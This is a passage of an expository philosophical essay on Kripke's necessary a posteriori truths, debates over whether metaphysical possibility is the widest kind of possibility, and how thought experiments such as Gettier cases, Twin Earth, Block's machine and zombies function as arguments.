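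Nathan Salmón's *How Not to Derive Essentialism from the Theory of Reference* (1979, published under the spelling "Salmon") identifies a gap in Kripke's argument. The argument shows that D could not have been B, but Kripke needed to show that *no* table from block C could have been B. The argument does not rule out a possible world in which the carpenter made B itself from C. Closing the gap requires the premise that only one possible table could come from C, which is a substantial claim about how a table's identity depends on its material. Salmón found Kripke's conclusion plausible and objected only to the derivation. In the preface to the 1980 edition, Kripke accepted that the footnote had problems he had not noticed, but said that Salmón's reconstruction did not match his intention and that he had not meant to derive the conclusion from a theory of reference alone.

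Small differences in a thing's material cause a separate difficulty. If one chip of the table had been different, we would still call it the same table, but not if too many had been. A series of changes, each too small to matter alone, could therefore lead from the actual table to one that shares none of its wood. Kripke acknowledged this vagueness and suggested that strict identity might apply only to the molecules, with a looser relation between the tables they make up. The ice table is a clearer case because it shares no material with the wooden one.

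### Contingent truths that we can know a priori

Kripke also thought that some contingent truths are a priori. Suppose someone fixes the reference of "one metre" as the length that a certain stick in Paris has at a certain moment. That person knows, without measuring anything, that the stick is one metre long at that moment. But if someone had heated the stick beforehand, it would have been longer than a metre. So it is contingent that the stick is one metre long.

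The philosopher Gareth Evans gave a similar example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Let "Julius" refer rigidly to whoever in fact invented the zip, if anyone did. You then seem to know, without any evidence, that if Julius exists, Julius invented the zip. But Julius could have become a salesperson instead, so this truth is not necessary.

| | Necessary | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
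| **A priori** | 9 is greater than 7 | If Julius exists, Julius invented the zip |
| **A posteriori** | If Hesperus exists, Hesperus is Phosphorus | Nixon won the 1968 election |

One might object that introducing a name can't teach you anything about the history of the zip. Kripke had some sympathy with this worry. In a footnote he wrote that a person who fixes the metre by the stick has, in some sense, not learned a new fact about the world. He thought that someone might be able to reformulate the principle that everything a priori is necessary so that such cases were not counterexamples, although he didn't know how.

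Even so, the example shows that a state of affairs can be metaphysically possible without being epistemically possible in the idealised sense. We can rule out that Julius exists and did not invent the zip by reasoning from the stipulation, yet things could have been that way. "Water is not H<sub>2</sub>O" is epistemically possible in this sense but metaphysically impossible, so neither kind of possibility guarantees the other.

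### Doubts about essences

An essential property of a thing is one it could not have existed without. Essentialism is the view that things have such properties however we describe them. Quine thought this made little sense. When Kripke lectured, astronomers counted nine planets, so "9" and "the number of planets" picked out the same number. It is necessary that 9 is odd, but not that the number of planets is odd, since there might have been eight. So a number seems to be necessarily odd under one description but not under another. Quine warned that logicians who ignored this would end up in the "metaphysical jungle of Aristotelian essentialism".

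Kripke answered with an everyday case. Someone points at Nixon and says, "That's the guy who might have lost." A second person objects that Nixon might have lost if you describe him as "Nixon", but not if you describe him as "the winner". The second person seems to be defending a philosophical theory, since we ordinarily take "might have lost" to be true of the man himself. Likewise, 9 itself could not have been even, and "the number of planets" is not a rigid way of referring to it.

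This is a good reply to the charge that essentialism is unintelligible, but it does not show which properties, if any, are essential. Kripke acknowledged that this was a further question. Divers, in *De Re Modality in the Late 20th Century*, compares Quine's scepticism with the later theories of Kripke, David Lewis and Kit Fine, and defends the insights behind Quine's scepticism.

In the case of water, the premise most open to doubt is that a liquid is the same substance as ours only if it has the same basic chemical composition. Rigidity does not establish this, because it guarantees only that "water" refers to the same substance in every world, and leaves open what it takes to be that substance. Someone might hold that anything clear and drinkable that falls as rain is a form of water, so XYZ would have been water too. The best evidence against this is how people treat similar cases. We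 don't regard fool's gold as a type of gold, although prospectors mistook it for gold, and people made that distinction long before they knew about atomic numbers.

Ordinary usage may be less definite about water than about gold. In *Comment on Fodor's "Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem"* (1982), Putnam wrote that he would translate the Twin Earth word as "water", and that his purpose would determine whether he added a footnote about XYZ.

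Kripke considered people who think there could have been another form of heat or gold besides ours. He disagreed with them, but suggested that they could replace "heat" with "our heat" in his examples. The same change works for water. If "our water" refers only to the substance in our lakes, then XYZ is not our water, even if it is water in some broader sense. But someone who rejects the link between substance and composition altogether will not accept that even our water had to be H<sub>2</sub>O.

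The example of Hesperus and Phosphorus doesn't depend on any view about what things must be made of. The conclusion that Hesperus could not have been distinct from Phosphorus follows from the astronomical discovery that they are the same planet, the rigidity of the two names, and the principle that a thing could not have been distinct from itself. A critic who thinks that XYZ would have been water, and that a carpenter could have made Kripke's table from ice, must still reject one of these premises or accept that a truth can be necessary without being a priori.

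## Is metaphysical possibility a kind of its own?

The idea of gold with atomic number 78 involves no contradiction, yet such gold is metaphysically impossible if Kripke was right. Some philosophers think that it is impossible in every sense that concerns the world itself, and that the lack of a contradiction reflects only our words and concepts. Others think that it is possible in one legitimate sense and impossible in another. A few doubt that there is a distinct metaphysical sense of "possible".

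### The widest sense of "possible"

Metaphysical possibility is usually taken to be wider than physical possibility, and many philosophers hold that no kind of possibility is wider still. Clarke-Doane collects statements of this view in *Metaphysical and Absolute Possibility*. Robert Stalnaker calls metaphysical necessity "necessity in the widest sense", and Timothy Williamson calls metaphysical modality the "maximal objective modality". David Lewis defined metaphysical possibility as the widest kind. Kripke was more cautious. He described his examples as "necessary in the highest degree", but added "whatever that means".

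The claim leaves aside epistemic possibility and remarks about rules, such as "You can't turn right on a red light".

The best argument for this view comes from *The Bounds of Possibility* (2021) by Cian Dorr, John Hawthorne and Juhani Yli-Vakkuri. It extends the reasoning behind the necessity of identity from things to properties. In Salmón's simplified version, the argument about gold goes as follows:

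1. It is necessary, in the strongest sense, that every golden thing is golden.
2. Being golden is the same property as being made of atoms with 79 protons.
3. Therefore it is necessary, in the strongest sense, that every golden thing is made of atoms with 79 protons.

If this is right, gold with 78 protons is as impossible as gold that is not gold. Dorr, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri add that people who think otherwise are repeating a mistake Kripke exposed, which is to infer that a truth could have been false from the fact that we cannot know it a priori.

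Salmón accepts that line 3 follows from the premises, as well as the parallel argument that it is necessary in the strongest sense that Hesperus is Phosphorus. He objects to line 2. Dorr, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri defend it by pointing out that scientists seem to investigate such identities. Salmón replies that scientists discovered which atomic structure gold has. Perhaps nothing could have been gold without that structure, but it doesn't follow that being gold and having the structure are the same property.

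He also argues that being golden and being made of atoms with 79 protons are distinct. If they were the same, "Every golden thing is golden" and "Every golden thing is made of atoms with 79 protons" would express the same proposition. But anyone can know the first a priori, whereas the second took scientific work to discover, and a single proposition cannot be both a priori and a posteriori.

Lewis, Stalnaker and Williamson are sympathetic to a theory that would block this reply. It holds that propositions true in exactly the same metaphysically possible worlds are the same proposition, so the two sentences about gold express the same truth. A serious drawback of the theory is that it implies that "1 + 1 = 2" expresses the same proposition as the most difficult theorem in mathematics. Salmón thinks that an argument about the widest kind of possibility cannot rely on such a contentious theory.

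He seems right that line 2 lacks support. But even if being gold and having 79 protons are two properties, it doesn't follow that one could occur without the other. Having three sides and having three angles, for example, are different properties, but any closed figure with one has the other. Salmón does argue directly that gold has atomic number 78 in some logically possible worlds, and that if being gold and having 79 protons were the same property, nothing in any world could have one without the other. But his opponents deny that those "worlds" are ways things could have been, so this argument assumes part of what is in dispute.

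### Julius Caesar and the numbers

Salmón also gives an example that does not depend on chemistry. Frege once asked how we know that Julius Caesar is not a number. Salmón thinks that Caesar is not a number in any metaphysically possible world. But he says that supposing Caesar is the number one does not lead to a contradiction in logic or mathematics, and he thinks the meanings of the words do not rule it out either. So on his view, it is logically possible but metaphysically impossible for Caesar to be a number. Salmón says the same about the idea that he himself is a Shakespearean sonnet.

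The claim about meaning is open to question. Salmón acknowledges that Frege probably thought "Caesar is not a number" was true by virtue of its meaning, and anyone who agrees with Frege will find a contradiction in the story.

Even if the story is consistent, it is harder to explain why we should call it possible in any sense. Propositional logic deals only with words such as "and" and "not" that operate on whole sentences, so by its rules alone "Some women are billionaires, and no billionaires are women" is consistent. Salmón doubts that this makes it possible in any genuine sense. He therefore agrees that passing a formal test is not always enough, and his opponents can reply that the story of Caesar the number has merely passed a stricter one. He needs a reason to treat the stricter test as sufficient, but he says only that logical possibility is "arguably" the widest kind.

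### Possibly possible

Salmón has a different argument that metaphysical possibility is not the widest kind, and it does not require us to count every consistent story as possible. It concerns what happens when we repeat words like "possibly". Logicians have developed several systems for reasoning about necessity, and three are important here:

- **T** includes the principle that whatever is necessary is true (□P → P).
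- **S4** adds to T the principle that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary (□P → □□P). This amounts to saying that whatever is possibly possible is possible.
- **S5** adds to T the principle that whatever is possible is necessarily possible (◇P → □◇P). The extra principle of S4 follows from this.

We can picture each world as having a list of the worlds that are possible relative to it. In T, every world is on its own list. In S4, if world B is on A's list and world C is on B's list, then C is on A's list too. In S5, every world on A's list has the same list as A, so we can drop the lists and talk about the possible worlds.

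Most philosophers who think that metaphysical possibility is the widest kind assume that S5 is the right system for it. Salmón thinks that only T is correct, following an argument that Hugh Chandler published in 1976. Suppose a ship is made of 100 planks, and its builders could have made the same ship with up to ten different planks, but any further change would have given them a different ship. (The exact number doesn't matter.) Then there is a possible world where they used ten different planks, and in that world they could have changed ten more. So it is possibly possible for the ship to have twenty different planks, but it is not possible, because twenty is too many. This contradicts S4, and therefore S5.

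Whether metaphysical possibility obeys S4 matters for the dispute because the widest kind of possibility has to obey it. If it is possible in some way that something is possible in some way, then that thing is itself possible in some way. So if metaphysical possibility does not obey S4, being possibly possible is a wider kind of possibility.

Lewis complained that this approach just ignores possible worlds that someone finds inconvenient. He asked why a world where the ship has twenty different planks should not be called possible. Salmón answers that a world is a complete way for things to be, and some ways for things to be are ways they could not have been. In a letter to Salmón in February 1987, Kripke wrote that he was "getting closer to thinking" that Salmón's treatment of the ship was right.

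The argument depends on the idea that a ship could originally have had slightly different planks but not very different ones. You can keep S5 by denying that a ship's original planks matter at all, or by holding that it could not have had even one different plank. Neither option appeals to someone who shares Kripke's intuitions about the table and the ice.

### A restricted kind of possibility

Clarke-Doane calls it "an article of faith" that metaphysical possibility is the widest kind of possibility. He points to systems of logic in which it is possible that you had different parents, that Hesperus is not Phosphorus, and that there are only finitely many primes. He looks for a reason to disqualify these possibilities, but they do not concern what anyone knows or what any rule permits, and whatever is necessary in these systems is true. If we insist that identities are necessary, we can use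 a system in which they are, and it will still be possible that you had different parents.

One could reply that such systems don't describe how the world could have been, but Clarke-Doane asks what entitles us to say this. Kripke said we can simply stipulate that we are talking about Nixon in a situation where he lost, and Clarke-Doane sees no reason why we can't do the same for a situation where Nixon had different parents. He concludes that we get metaphysical possibility from logical possibility by holding more truths fixed, just as we are usually thought to get physical possibility from metaphysical possibility.

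A common approach distinguishes kinds of possibility and necessity by which truths we hold fixed. On this approach, a proposition P is necessary relative to a body of truths T if T logically entails P. When T is the laws of nature, this gives physical necessity. When T is the truths about the natures of things, such as that gold has 79 protons, it gives metaphysical necessity.

The difficulty is that we can define a kind of necessity relative to any truths at all. In *The Varieties of (Relative) Modality*, Leech (2015) considers "Argos necessity", which is necessity relative to the truths about items in the catalogue of Argos, a British retailer. She answers that a kind of necessity is as important as the truths it is relative to, and the laws of nature are more important than a shop's catalogue. Kit Fine objects that this leaves out the special force of natural necessity. He thinks that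 metaphysical, natural and normative necessity are each basic, so we cannot define any of them in terms of the others.

Mallozzi, in *What Is Absolute Modality?*, accepts that logical possibility is wider but denies that this makes metaphysical possibility less important, because metaphysicians are interested in how things could really have been, given their natures. This seems a reasonable answer to the claim that philosophers should focus on a wider notion. But it relies on the difference between what could *really* have been and what merely involves no contradiction, and Clarke-Doane's challenge was to explain that difference without assuming that metaphysical possibility is special.

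### One set of worlds

Chalmers wrote in 1996 that "the metaphysically possible worlds are just the logically possible worlds". He can still accept Kripke's conclusion that water is necessarily H2O. Both Chalmers and Salmón accept a possible world in which another liquid, XYZ, fills the lakes. Salmón thinks there is also a logically possible world, which could not have been actual, where water itself is XYZ. Chalmers rejects this second world because he thinks the way the word "water" works already explains why we cannot truly call XYZ water.

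This view is attractively simple, but an explanation that works for water may not work for everything. Salmón would say that the story in which Caesar is a number is consistent, yet no possible world fits it under any description. A defender of Chalmers's view could reply that we can rule the story out a priori by thinking about what numbers and people are, so it isn't logically possible in the relevant sense. Physicalists who accept that zombies involve no contradiction must likewise either find a possible world that the zombie story misdescribes or say that some consistent stories correspond to no possible world.

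### Could the laws of nature have been different?

In *Causal and Metaphysical Necessity*, Shoemaker (1998) defends his view that causal laws hold in every possible world because properties have their causal features essentially. These features include how things can come to have a property and what the property enables them to do.

Shoemaker says that when we seem to imagine someone surviving a huge dose of strychnine, we are really imagining a substance that passes certain tests for strychnine and a creature that passes certain tests for being human. Philosophers who follow Kripke give the same kind of explanation when people think they can imagine gold that is not an element, so they cannot dismiss Shoemaker's reply without argument.

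This answers an objection but gives us no reason to think that the laws are necessary. Shoemaker's positive argument is that if two properties had exactly the same causal features, we could never refer to one rather than the other. That may show that no two properties in our world share all their causal features. But Shoemaker himself says that the real disagreement is about whether the same property could have had different causal features in another world, and his argument leaves this open. He acknowledged that his was a minority view. Kripke did not rule it out, saying that physical necessity "might turn out to be necessity in the highest degree".

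Salmón has a different reason for rejecting the usual picture, in which everything physically possible is also metaphysically possible. The laws of physics apply to the wood in Kripke's table but don't cover whether the object is a table. So it is consistent with those laws for this very object to be a large, table-shaped vase. But Kripke suggested that being a table is essential to it. If he was right, it is physically possible but metaphysically impossible for the object to be a vase.

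### Do we need the notion at all?

The logician Graham Priest (2018), in *Metaphysical necessity*, accepts that some truths are necessary because of the meanings of words and that others are necessary because of the laws of nature. He doubts that there is a further, metaphysical kind. His method is to answer Kripke's stories with stories of his own:

- The gods turn Socrates into a frog, who goes on wondering about piety until Plato's kiss restores him. It is natural to say that Socrates was a frog for a while, so perhaps he is not essentially human.
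- Priest is born in Japan to Japanese parents, who are surprised by how he looks. The story is about Priest and not merely about someone like him.
- The universe starts out with different laws and is made of plasma, and some of the plasma later turns into H<sub>2</sub>O. It is natural to say that water became H<sub>2</sub>O.

Priest does not claim that these things are possible. He thinks his stories are as persuasive as Kripke's, and that we should therefore suspend judgement. He adds that the last story requires different laws, so if water must be H<sub>2</sub>O, that may be only a physical necessity.

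Priest also questions the proof that identities are necessary. Mary can believe that Mark Twain is a writer without believing that Samuel Clemens is, although they are the same man. So we can't always swap two names for the same thing, and Priest asks why we should be able to do so after "necessarily". He gives the example of a zygote that develops into one foetus but could have split and produced twins. He suggests that each twin would have been the foetus that actually exists, so things that are identical could have been distinct.

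The stories about Socrates and Priest show that intuitions about origins and kinds are less secure than Kripke's examples suggest. The twins are a weaker reason to doubt that Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus, because if the material that formed Venus had formed two planets instead, nothing would have made one of them Hesperus and the other Phosphorus. Divers (2018), in *W(h)ither Metaphysical Necessity?*, defends a related scepticism on practical grounds. He argues that we can reasonably doubt whether we need the notion of metaphysical necessity, and that appeals to its role in explanation or in reasoning about what would have happened do not easily remove the doubt.

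The philosopher of science John Norton (2022), in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, recognises only logical and empirical possibility. He counts something as empirically possible if our evidence gives it some positive support. He allows us to set a minimum level of support, such as a probability of 0.001. On that standard, it is not empirically possible for ten tosses of a fair coin to produce no heads, because the probability is 1 in 1,024.

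Norton thinks the supposed necessity of gold's atomic number only records how we use the word "gold". He says the chemistry would have been the same if we had also used the word for iron pyrites. Kripke could agree, because his claim is about the element, not the word. They disagree over whether there are any facts about what that element could have been, beyond those our evidence supports. Norton holds that we can't learn facts about the world without experience.

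Norton also tries to explain physical possibility as a form of empirical possibility. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, is sympathetic to Norton's project but shows that this explanation fails if "physically possible" has its usual meaning. A completely empty universe is consistent with the laws of most physical theories, so it is physically possible according to them. But no evidence could support the claim that the universe is empty, since evidence has to come from something that exists. Gyenis points out that physical possibility is instead a special case of what Norton calls logical possibility, which is consistency with a given set of propositions, in this case the laws.

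He regards this as a reason to prefer Norton's notion to the usual one. According to quantum mechanics, there is an extremely small but non-zero probability that a person asleep in bed will be levitating above it two seconds later. Such levitation is therefore physically possible in the usual sense, although we have overwhelming evidence that it won't happen.

### What a consistent story proves

If someone proves that a story contains no contradiction, even given the meanings of its words, what they have established depends on which of these views is right.

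| View | What the consistent story establishes |
|---|---|
| Metaphysical possibility is the widest objective kind (Dorr, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri) | Nothing yet about what could have been, because the story may be as impossible as gold that is not gold |
| Logical possibility is wider (Salmón) | The story is logically possible, but it may still be metaphysically impossible |
| There is one set of worlds (Chalmers) | If no amount of reasoning would rule the story out, some possible world fits it, though we may have used the wrong words to describe that world |
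| The laws are necessary (Shoemaker) | Nothing yet about what could have been, because the story may give a property causal features that it could not have had |
| There may be no distinct metaphysical kind (Priest) | The story is possible as far as meanings go, and it may be physically impossible, but there may be no further question to answer |
| Metaphysical possibility is one restriction among many (Clarke-Doane) | The story describes a way the world could have been, in a sense wider than the metaphysical one |
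| Only logical and empirical possibility are defensible (Norton) | The story is logically possible, but it takes evidence to show that it is empirically possible |

A philosopher whose theory conflicts with the story can reply that the theory is only meant to hold in every metaphysically possible world. On Salmón's view, this reply is enough unless the critic can show that the story is metaphysically possible. On Clarke-Doane's view, the philosopher can give the same reply, but the critic can then ask why a theory of what something is should cover only those worlds. If Chalmers is right, the philosopher must also explain which possible world the story misdescribes.

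## The argument inside a thought experiment

A story about a clock contradicts a theory of knowledge only with added premises that connect the two. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson set out the premises behind Gettier's cases. His reconstruction applies equally well to the woman who reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

### The stopped clock in symbols

The theory that knowledge is justified true belief implies a claim of necessity. Let Kxp mean that person x knows proposition p, and let Jxp mean that x has a justified true belief in p. The target is then:

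□∀x∀p(Kxp ↔ Jxp)

In words, it is necessary that a person knows a proposition if and only if they have a justified true belief in it. Now let Cxp mean that x is related to p as the woman in the story is related to the proposition that it is two o'clock. If we adapt the version of Williamson's argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Intuition*, the case against the theory is:

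1. ◇∃x∃p Cxp. Someone could be in the woman's position.
2. ∃x∃p Cxp □→ ∀x∀p(Cxp → (Jxp ∧ ¬Kxp)). If someone were in that position, they would have a justified true belief without knowledge.
3. Therefore, ◇∃x∃p(Jxp ∧ ¬Kxp). Someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge.

Line 3 contradicts the target. The symbol □→ in line 2 expresses a counterfactual conditional, "If A were true, B would be true". On the standard account, this is true if B is true in the worlds most like ours in which A is true. "If you had dropped the glass, it would have broken" can be true even though you could have dropped it onto a cushion. Given line 1, there are worlds where someone is in the woman's position. Given line 2, this person has a justified true belief without knowledge in the nearest of those worlds. So there is at least one possible world of the kind the theory excludes.

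Some critics of thought experiments complain that philosophers rely on a mysterious faculty of intuition. Williamson thinks that judging line 2 requires no such faculty, because people judge counterfactuals all the time. Malmgren (2011), in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements*, gives the example of her judgment that if she had made the supper, it would have been inedible.

### Gaps in the story

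Williamson rejected a simpler version of line 2, on which, *necessarily*, anyone in the woman's position has a justified true belief without knowledge. His reason was that a story leaves most details open, and some ways of filling them in change the verdict.

Ichikawa and Jarvis (2007), in *Thought-experiment intuitions and truth in fiction*, show this with a story about a slow clock. Joe sees that a clock reads 10:15 and concludes that he has fifteen minutes before his 10:30 meeting. The clock is fifteen minutes slow, so it is already 10:30. But because of a secretary's mistake, the man he is meeting expects him at 10:45, so Joe does have fifteen minutes. His belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge.

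If Joe had ignored dozens of other clocks on the wall, each showing a different time, his belief would not be justified. If instead he knew that the man was watching him on closed-circuit television and would accurately predict that he needed fifteen minutes to reach the office, Joe would know how long he had. Both additions are consistent with every sentence of the original story. An author could write a longer story that excluded them, but Ichikawa and Jarvis point out that this is unnecessary because the short one works perfectly well.

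Malmgren finds similar gaps in other thought experiments. For example, Putnam's description of Twin Earth doesn't rule out that the speaker there has been travelling slowly back and forth to Earth, in which case his word "water" might also refer to our water.

Williamson's counterfactual avoids the problem as long as such additions are far-fetched. If someone had been in Joe's position, there would probably not have been dozens of clocks that disagreed. But the problem returns if an odd version of the story has really happened. Malmgren imagines discovering that her own uncle fits the description in one of Gettier's cases, but that he has good reason to think he hallucinates evidence of the kind he is relying on. He lacks justification, so it is false that anyone in that position would have a justified true belief without knowledge, yet nobody who learned about him would withdraw their verdict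 on Gettier's case.

Williamson replies that they should withdraw it, and that people are reluctant to admit mistakes. Malmgren calls this ad hoc, because a defender of the "necessarily" version could dismiss the wall of clocks in the same way. Ichikawa and Jarvis argue that, on Williamson's view, if somebody fits Joe's story in an unintended way, students who learn from the story are reasoning from a false premise to a true conclusion. The students would then have a justified true belief that knowledge is not justified true belief, but they would not know it.

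### Two rival reconstructions

Malmgren proposes that the verdict on the case is only a claim about possibility:

◇∃x∃p(Cxp ∧ Jxp ∧ ¬Kxp)

Someone could be in the woman's position and have a justified true belief without knowledge. One unusual uncle does not make this claim false, and the claim contradicts the theory without a second premise.

One objection is that the claim is too weak. Someone who judges that the woman doesn't know the time would be confused if they changed their mind on hearing that she has two sons. But "Someone in her position could lack knowledge" doesn't contradict "Someone in her position with two sons could have it". Malmgren answers that the confusion concerns the person's reasons. Suppose a teacher tells Anna to take her feet off the table but lets Balder keep his up. "Anna should take her feet down" doesn't contradict "Balder may keep his up", but the teacher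 is inconsistent because the reason for the first judgement applies equally to Balder. Malmgren adds that we would be just as confused if we changed our minds in this way about a *real* woman, and a judgement about a real woman is clearly not an implicit claim of necessity.

Geddes, in *Judgments about Thought Experiments*, objects that Malmgren's view cannot explain why certain wrong verdicts are wrong, or why certain pairs of opposite verdicts are inconsistent. Suppose a student insists that the woman does know the time. If verdicts are claims about possibility, the student is judging that someone in her position could know the time. That judgment is true, since she could also have heard the time on the radio, and it is compatible with the teacher's verdict. This seems a serious difficulty, because the teacher and the student are surely disagreeing. Geddes returns to a counterfactual account,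 but takes the verdict to concern what would *normally* be true of someone in the position described. On this account, Malmgren's uncle is merely an abnormal instance.

Ichikawa and Jarvis distinguish between a text and the story that it conveys. In their paper, a fictional professor tells Joe's story to a class. They never mention how many eyes a student called Brian has, but it is true in their fiction that he has two. It is likewise true in the story about Joe that there is no wall of conflicting clocks. Let S be the proposition that everything true in the story is the case. The argument is then:

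1. ◇S. The whole story could be true.
2. □(S → someone has a justified true belief without knowledge).
3. Therefore, someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge.

The unintended versions do not undermine line 2, because S excludes them. We need experience to understand stories, but Ichikawa and Jarvis compare this to needing English to follow a proof in English. Experience helps us grasp the premises without being evidence for them, so we can still know line 2 a priori.

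Countless things are true in a story, and a reader can't check that they could all be true together. Ichikawa and Jarvis reply that readers don't need to, because they fill in a story in a way that keeps it coherent. If an expected detail clashed with the rest, they would conclude that it was not part of the story. This is reasonable for Joe's story, but it doesn't help with the infinitely many Grim Reapers, where the contradiction follows from what the author stipulates.

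Malmgren argues against the general idea that a verdict on a philosophical case is a judgement about a fiction. The details we may add to a case depend on which theory we are testing, whereas the interpretation of *Hamlet* doesn't usually depend on such a purpose. In a well-known ethical case, someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man onto the track. If we are testing a moral theory, we may not add that killing him would cause a riot in which fifty people die. If we are testing a theory of knowledge, we may add the riot but not a second source of knowledge.

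The choice between these versions affects how we explain our knowledge of the verdict and our disagreements about it. It matters less to the refutation, because each version requires that someone could be in the position described and have a justified true belief without knowledge. Each version therefore depends on what "could" means.

### Matching the case to the claim

A claim is necessary in a given sense if it is true in every world that is possible in that sense. So *a counterexample to a theory must be possible in the same sense in which the theory is said to be necessary*. Call this the matching rule.

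The rule also applies to everyday claims. Ichikawa's *Modals and Modal Epistemology* (2015) lists remarks such as "No human can outrun a cheetah" and "It's impossible for a prisoner to escape from Guantanamo Bay". These are true in some conversations, although they would be false as claims about metaphysical possibility. A story in which a prisoner walks through the walls doesn't refute the remark about Guantanamo, because the speaker was talking only about what prisoners can do in circumstances like ours.

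On the usual view, everything physically possible is metaphysically possible, so a physically possible case counts against a claim of physical, metaphysical or conceptual necessity. A case that is merely conceptually possible counts only against a claim of conceptual necessity.

| Case | Target | Kind of possibility the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| The stopped clock | Knowledge is justified true belief in every possible world | Metaphysical, although it is also physically possible |
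| Twin Earth | What is in speakers' heads must settle what their words refer to | Metaphysical at most |
| Block's machine | "Intelligent" means "able to converse sensibly" | Conceptual |
| Galileo's falling bodies | Heavier bodies always fall faster | Only that someone could tie two balls together |
| The zombie | The physical facts metaphysically necessitate the facts about consciousness | Metaphysical |

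According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes proposed a stricter rule, that a legitimate thought experiment must not violate the known laws of nature. Her rule follows from the matching rule if a theory concerns only what the laws allow. If a theory is about what knowledge or the mind is, her rule needs a separate defence, such as the claim that we can't trust our verdicts about worlds with different laws.

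### The stopped clock and Twin Earth

The stopped clock meets any of these standards. Malmgren notes that philosophers could easily stage a Gettier case. You could stop a clock at two, wait until two the next day, and ask a visitor for the time. If the visitor lacked knowledge, justified true belief without knowledge would be possible in every sense, because whatever actually happens is possible. Critics can still dispute that the visitor lacks knowledge, but they cannot object that the case is too strange.

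Twin Earth seems to break the laws of nature, since under our laws a liquid with a long, complicated formula could hardly match water in every way people could notice. But Putnam was testing the theory that what is in speakers' heads settles what their words refer to. If this is supposed to follow from what reference is, it should remain true under a different chemistry. The objection from chemistry would therefore succeed only if the theory were a claim about speakers under our laws.

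Even then, Putnam had other examples. In one, people on another planet use the word "aluminium" for molybdenum and "molybdenum" for aluminium. If ordinary speakers can't tell the two metals apart, they can share beliefs about "aluminium" with people on Earth while referring to a different metal. Both metals are real, so this version needs no new chemistry. It also helps with a smaller problem: human bodies are mostly water, so a person on a Twin Earth without water could not be an exact physical duplicate of someone here.

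### Block's machine

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block attacked a theory, inspired by this test, that intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies in conversation.

Block imagined programmers who write out every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour, and store the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that sentence and types the next line. Each time the judge types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. The replies are as good as the programmers could make them, but the machine only looks them up, and Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

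Nobody could build this machine. Suppose the judge types a thousand words in the hour and has two sensible options for each word. That makes 2<sup>1000</sup> possible conversations, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even in a larger universe, under the laws of physics as we know them, a store of that size would either collapse into a black hole or be too large for a signal to cross within the hour.

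The machine's size doesn't matter if the theory is an analysis of the concept of intelligence. In that case, "This thing converses sensibly but isn't intelligent" should contain a contradiction, as "This bachelor is married" does, so Block needs only a coherent description of the machine. He replied to the objection about size along these lines. He also doubted that the theory could be an empirical hypothesis, because it is hard to see what evidence could show that intelligence *is* the capacity to converse.

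Someone could instead hold that the link between conversation and intelligence is like the link between having 79 protons and being gold, which is metaphysically necessary but not part of the concept. Block would then need the machine to be metaphysically possible. On the common view that the laws of nature could have been different, there could be a world where matter stores unlimited information and signals travel at any speed. Philosophers such as Shoemaker, who think the laws hold in every possible world, would not accept this.

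Block's machine could not exist under our laws of nature, so it is not a counterexample to the more modest theory that anything that could exist under those laws and converse sensibly for an hour is intelligent. A defender could also add a condition to the original theory, that the replies must not come from an impossibly large list. But the defender would then concede Block's main point, that how a thing produces its replies matters to whether it is intelligent.

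### Galileo's falling bodies

Sorensen's "necessity refuters" show that something a theory excludes is possible. His other category, the "possibility refuter", shows that several things can't all be true, although each may seem possible on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the story of an omnipotent God who tries to create a stone too heavy for God to lift.

Galileo's argument against Aristotle's account of falling bodies fits this second category. Aristotle held that heavier bodies fall faster. Imagine tying a musket ball to a cannon ball and dropping them:

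1. The cannon ball is heavier than the musket ball, so it falls faster on its own.
2. If a slower body is tied to a faster one, it holds the faster one back. So the tied pair falls more slowly than the cannon ball alone.
3. The pair weighs more than the cannon ball alone, so it falls faster than the cannon ball alone.
4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other.

Galileo needed to assume only that two balls can be tied together, which nobody doubts. If a theory implies a contradiction about such a case, it is false in every possible world where the case occurs, including ours.

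The contradiction follows from Aristotle's principle together with the assumption that a slower body holds a faster one back. An Aristotelian could reject the assumption and hold that the tied balls form a single new body, which falls faster than either. This reply has the awkward consequence that loosely tied balls, which are still two bodies, should suddenly speed up when someone tightens the knot.

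The argument also does not prove that all bodies fall at the same rate. If speed depended on density instead of weight, lead would fall faster than wood, and a lead ball tied to a wooden one would fall at some speed in between. This hypothesis involves no contradiction, and it took experiments to show that it is false.

Arguments of this type can also overlook a possibility. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined someone throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there is space beyond the edge. If it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it. Lucretius concluded that space has no edge and is therefore infinite. But a circle has a finite length and no end, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that space could be a three-dimensional version of this, finite but without an edge.

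### The mind and matter

Philosophers sometimes state physicalism as the claim that the mind is "nothing over and above" matter. This is stronger than the claim that brains produce consciousness by a law of nature. If a law connected brains with a separate, non-physical consciousness, that consciousness would be something over and above matter, even if no brain in our universe ever lacked it. So physicalists hold that the physical facts metaphysically necessitate all the others, and a counterexample to physicalism must be metaphysically possible.

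The zombie story therefore has different force against different theories:

- **Consciousness depends on the brain by a law of nature.** The story doesn't count against this, because the critic admits that zombies would break the law.
- **Words such as "conscious" mean something physical or behavioural.** A coherent story is enough to refute this, whether or not there could have been zombies.
- **The physical facts metaphysically necessitate consciousness.** The story refutes this only if there could really have been zombies.

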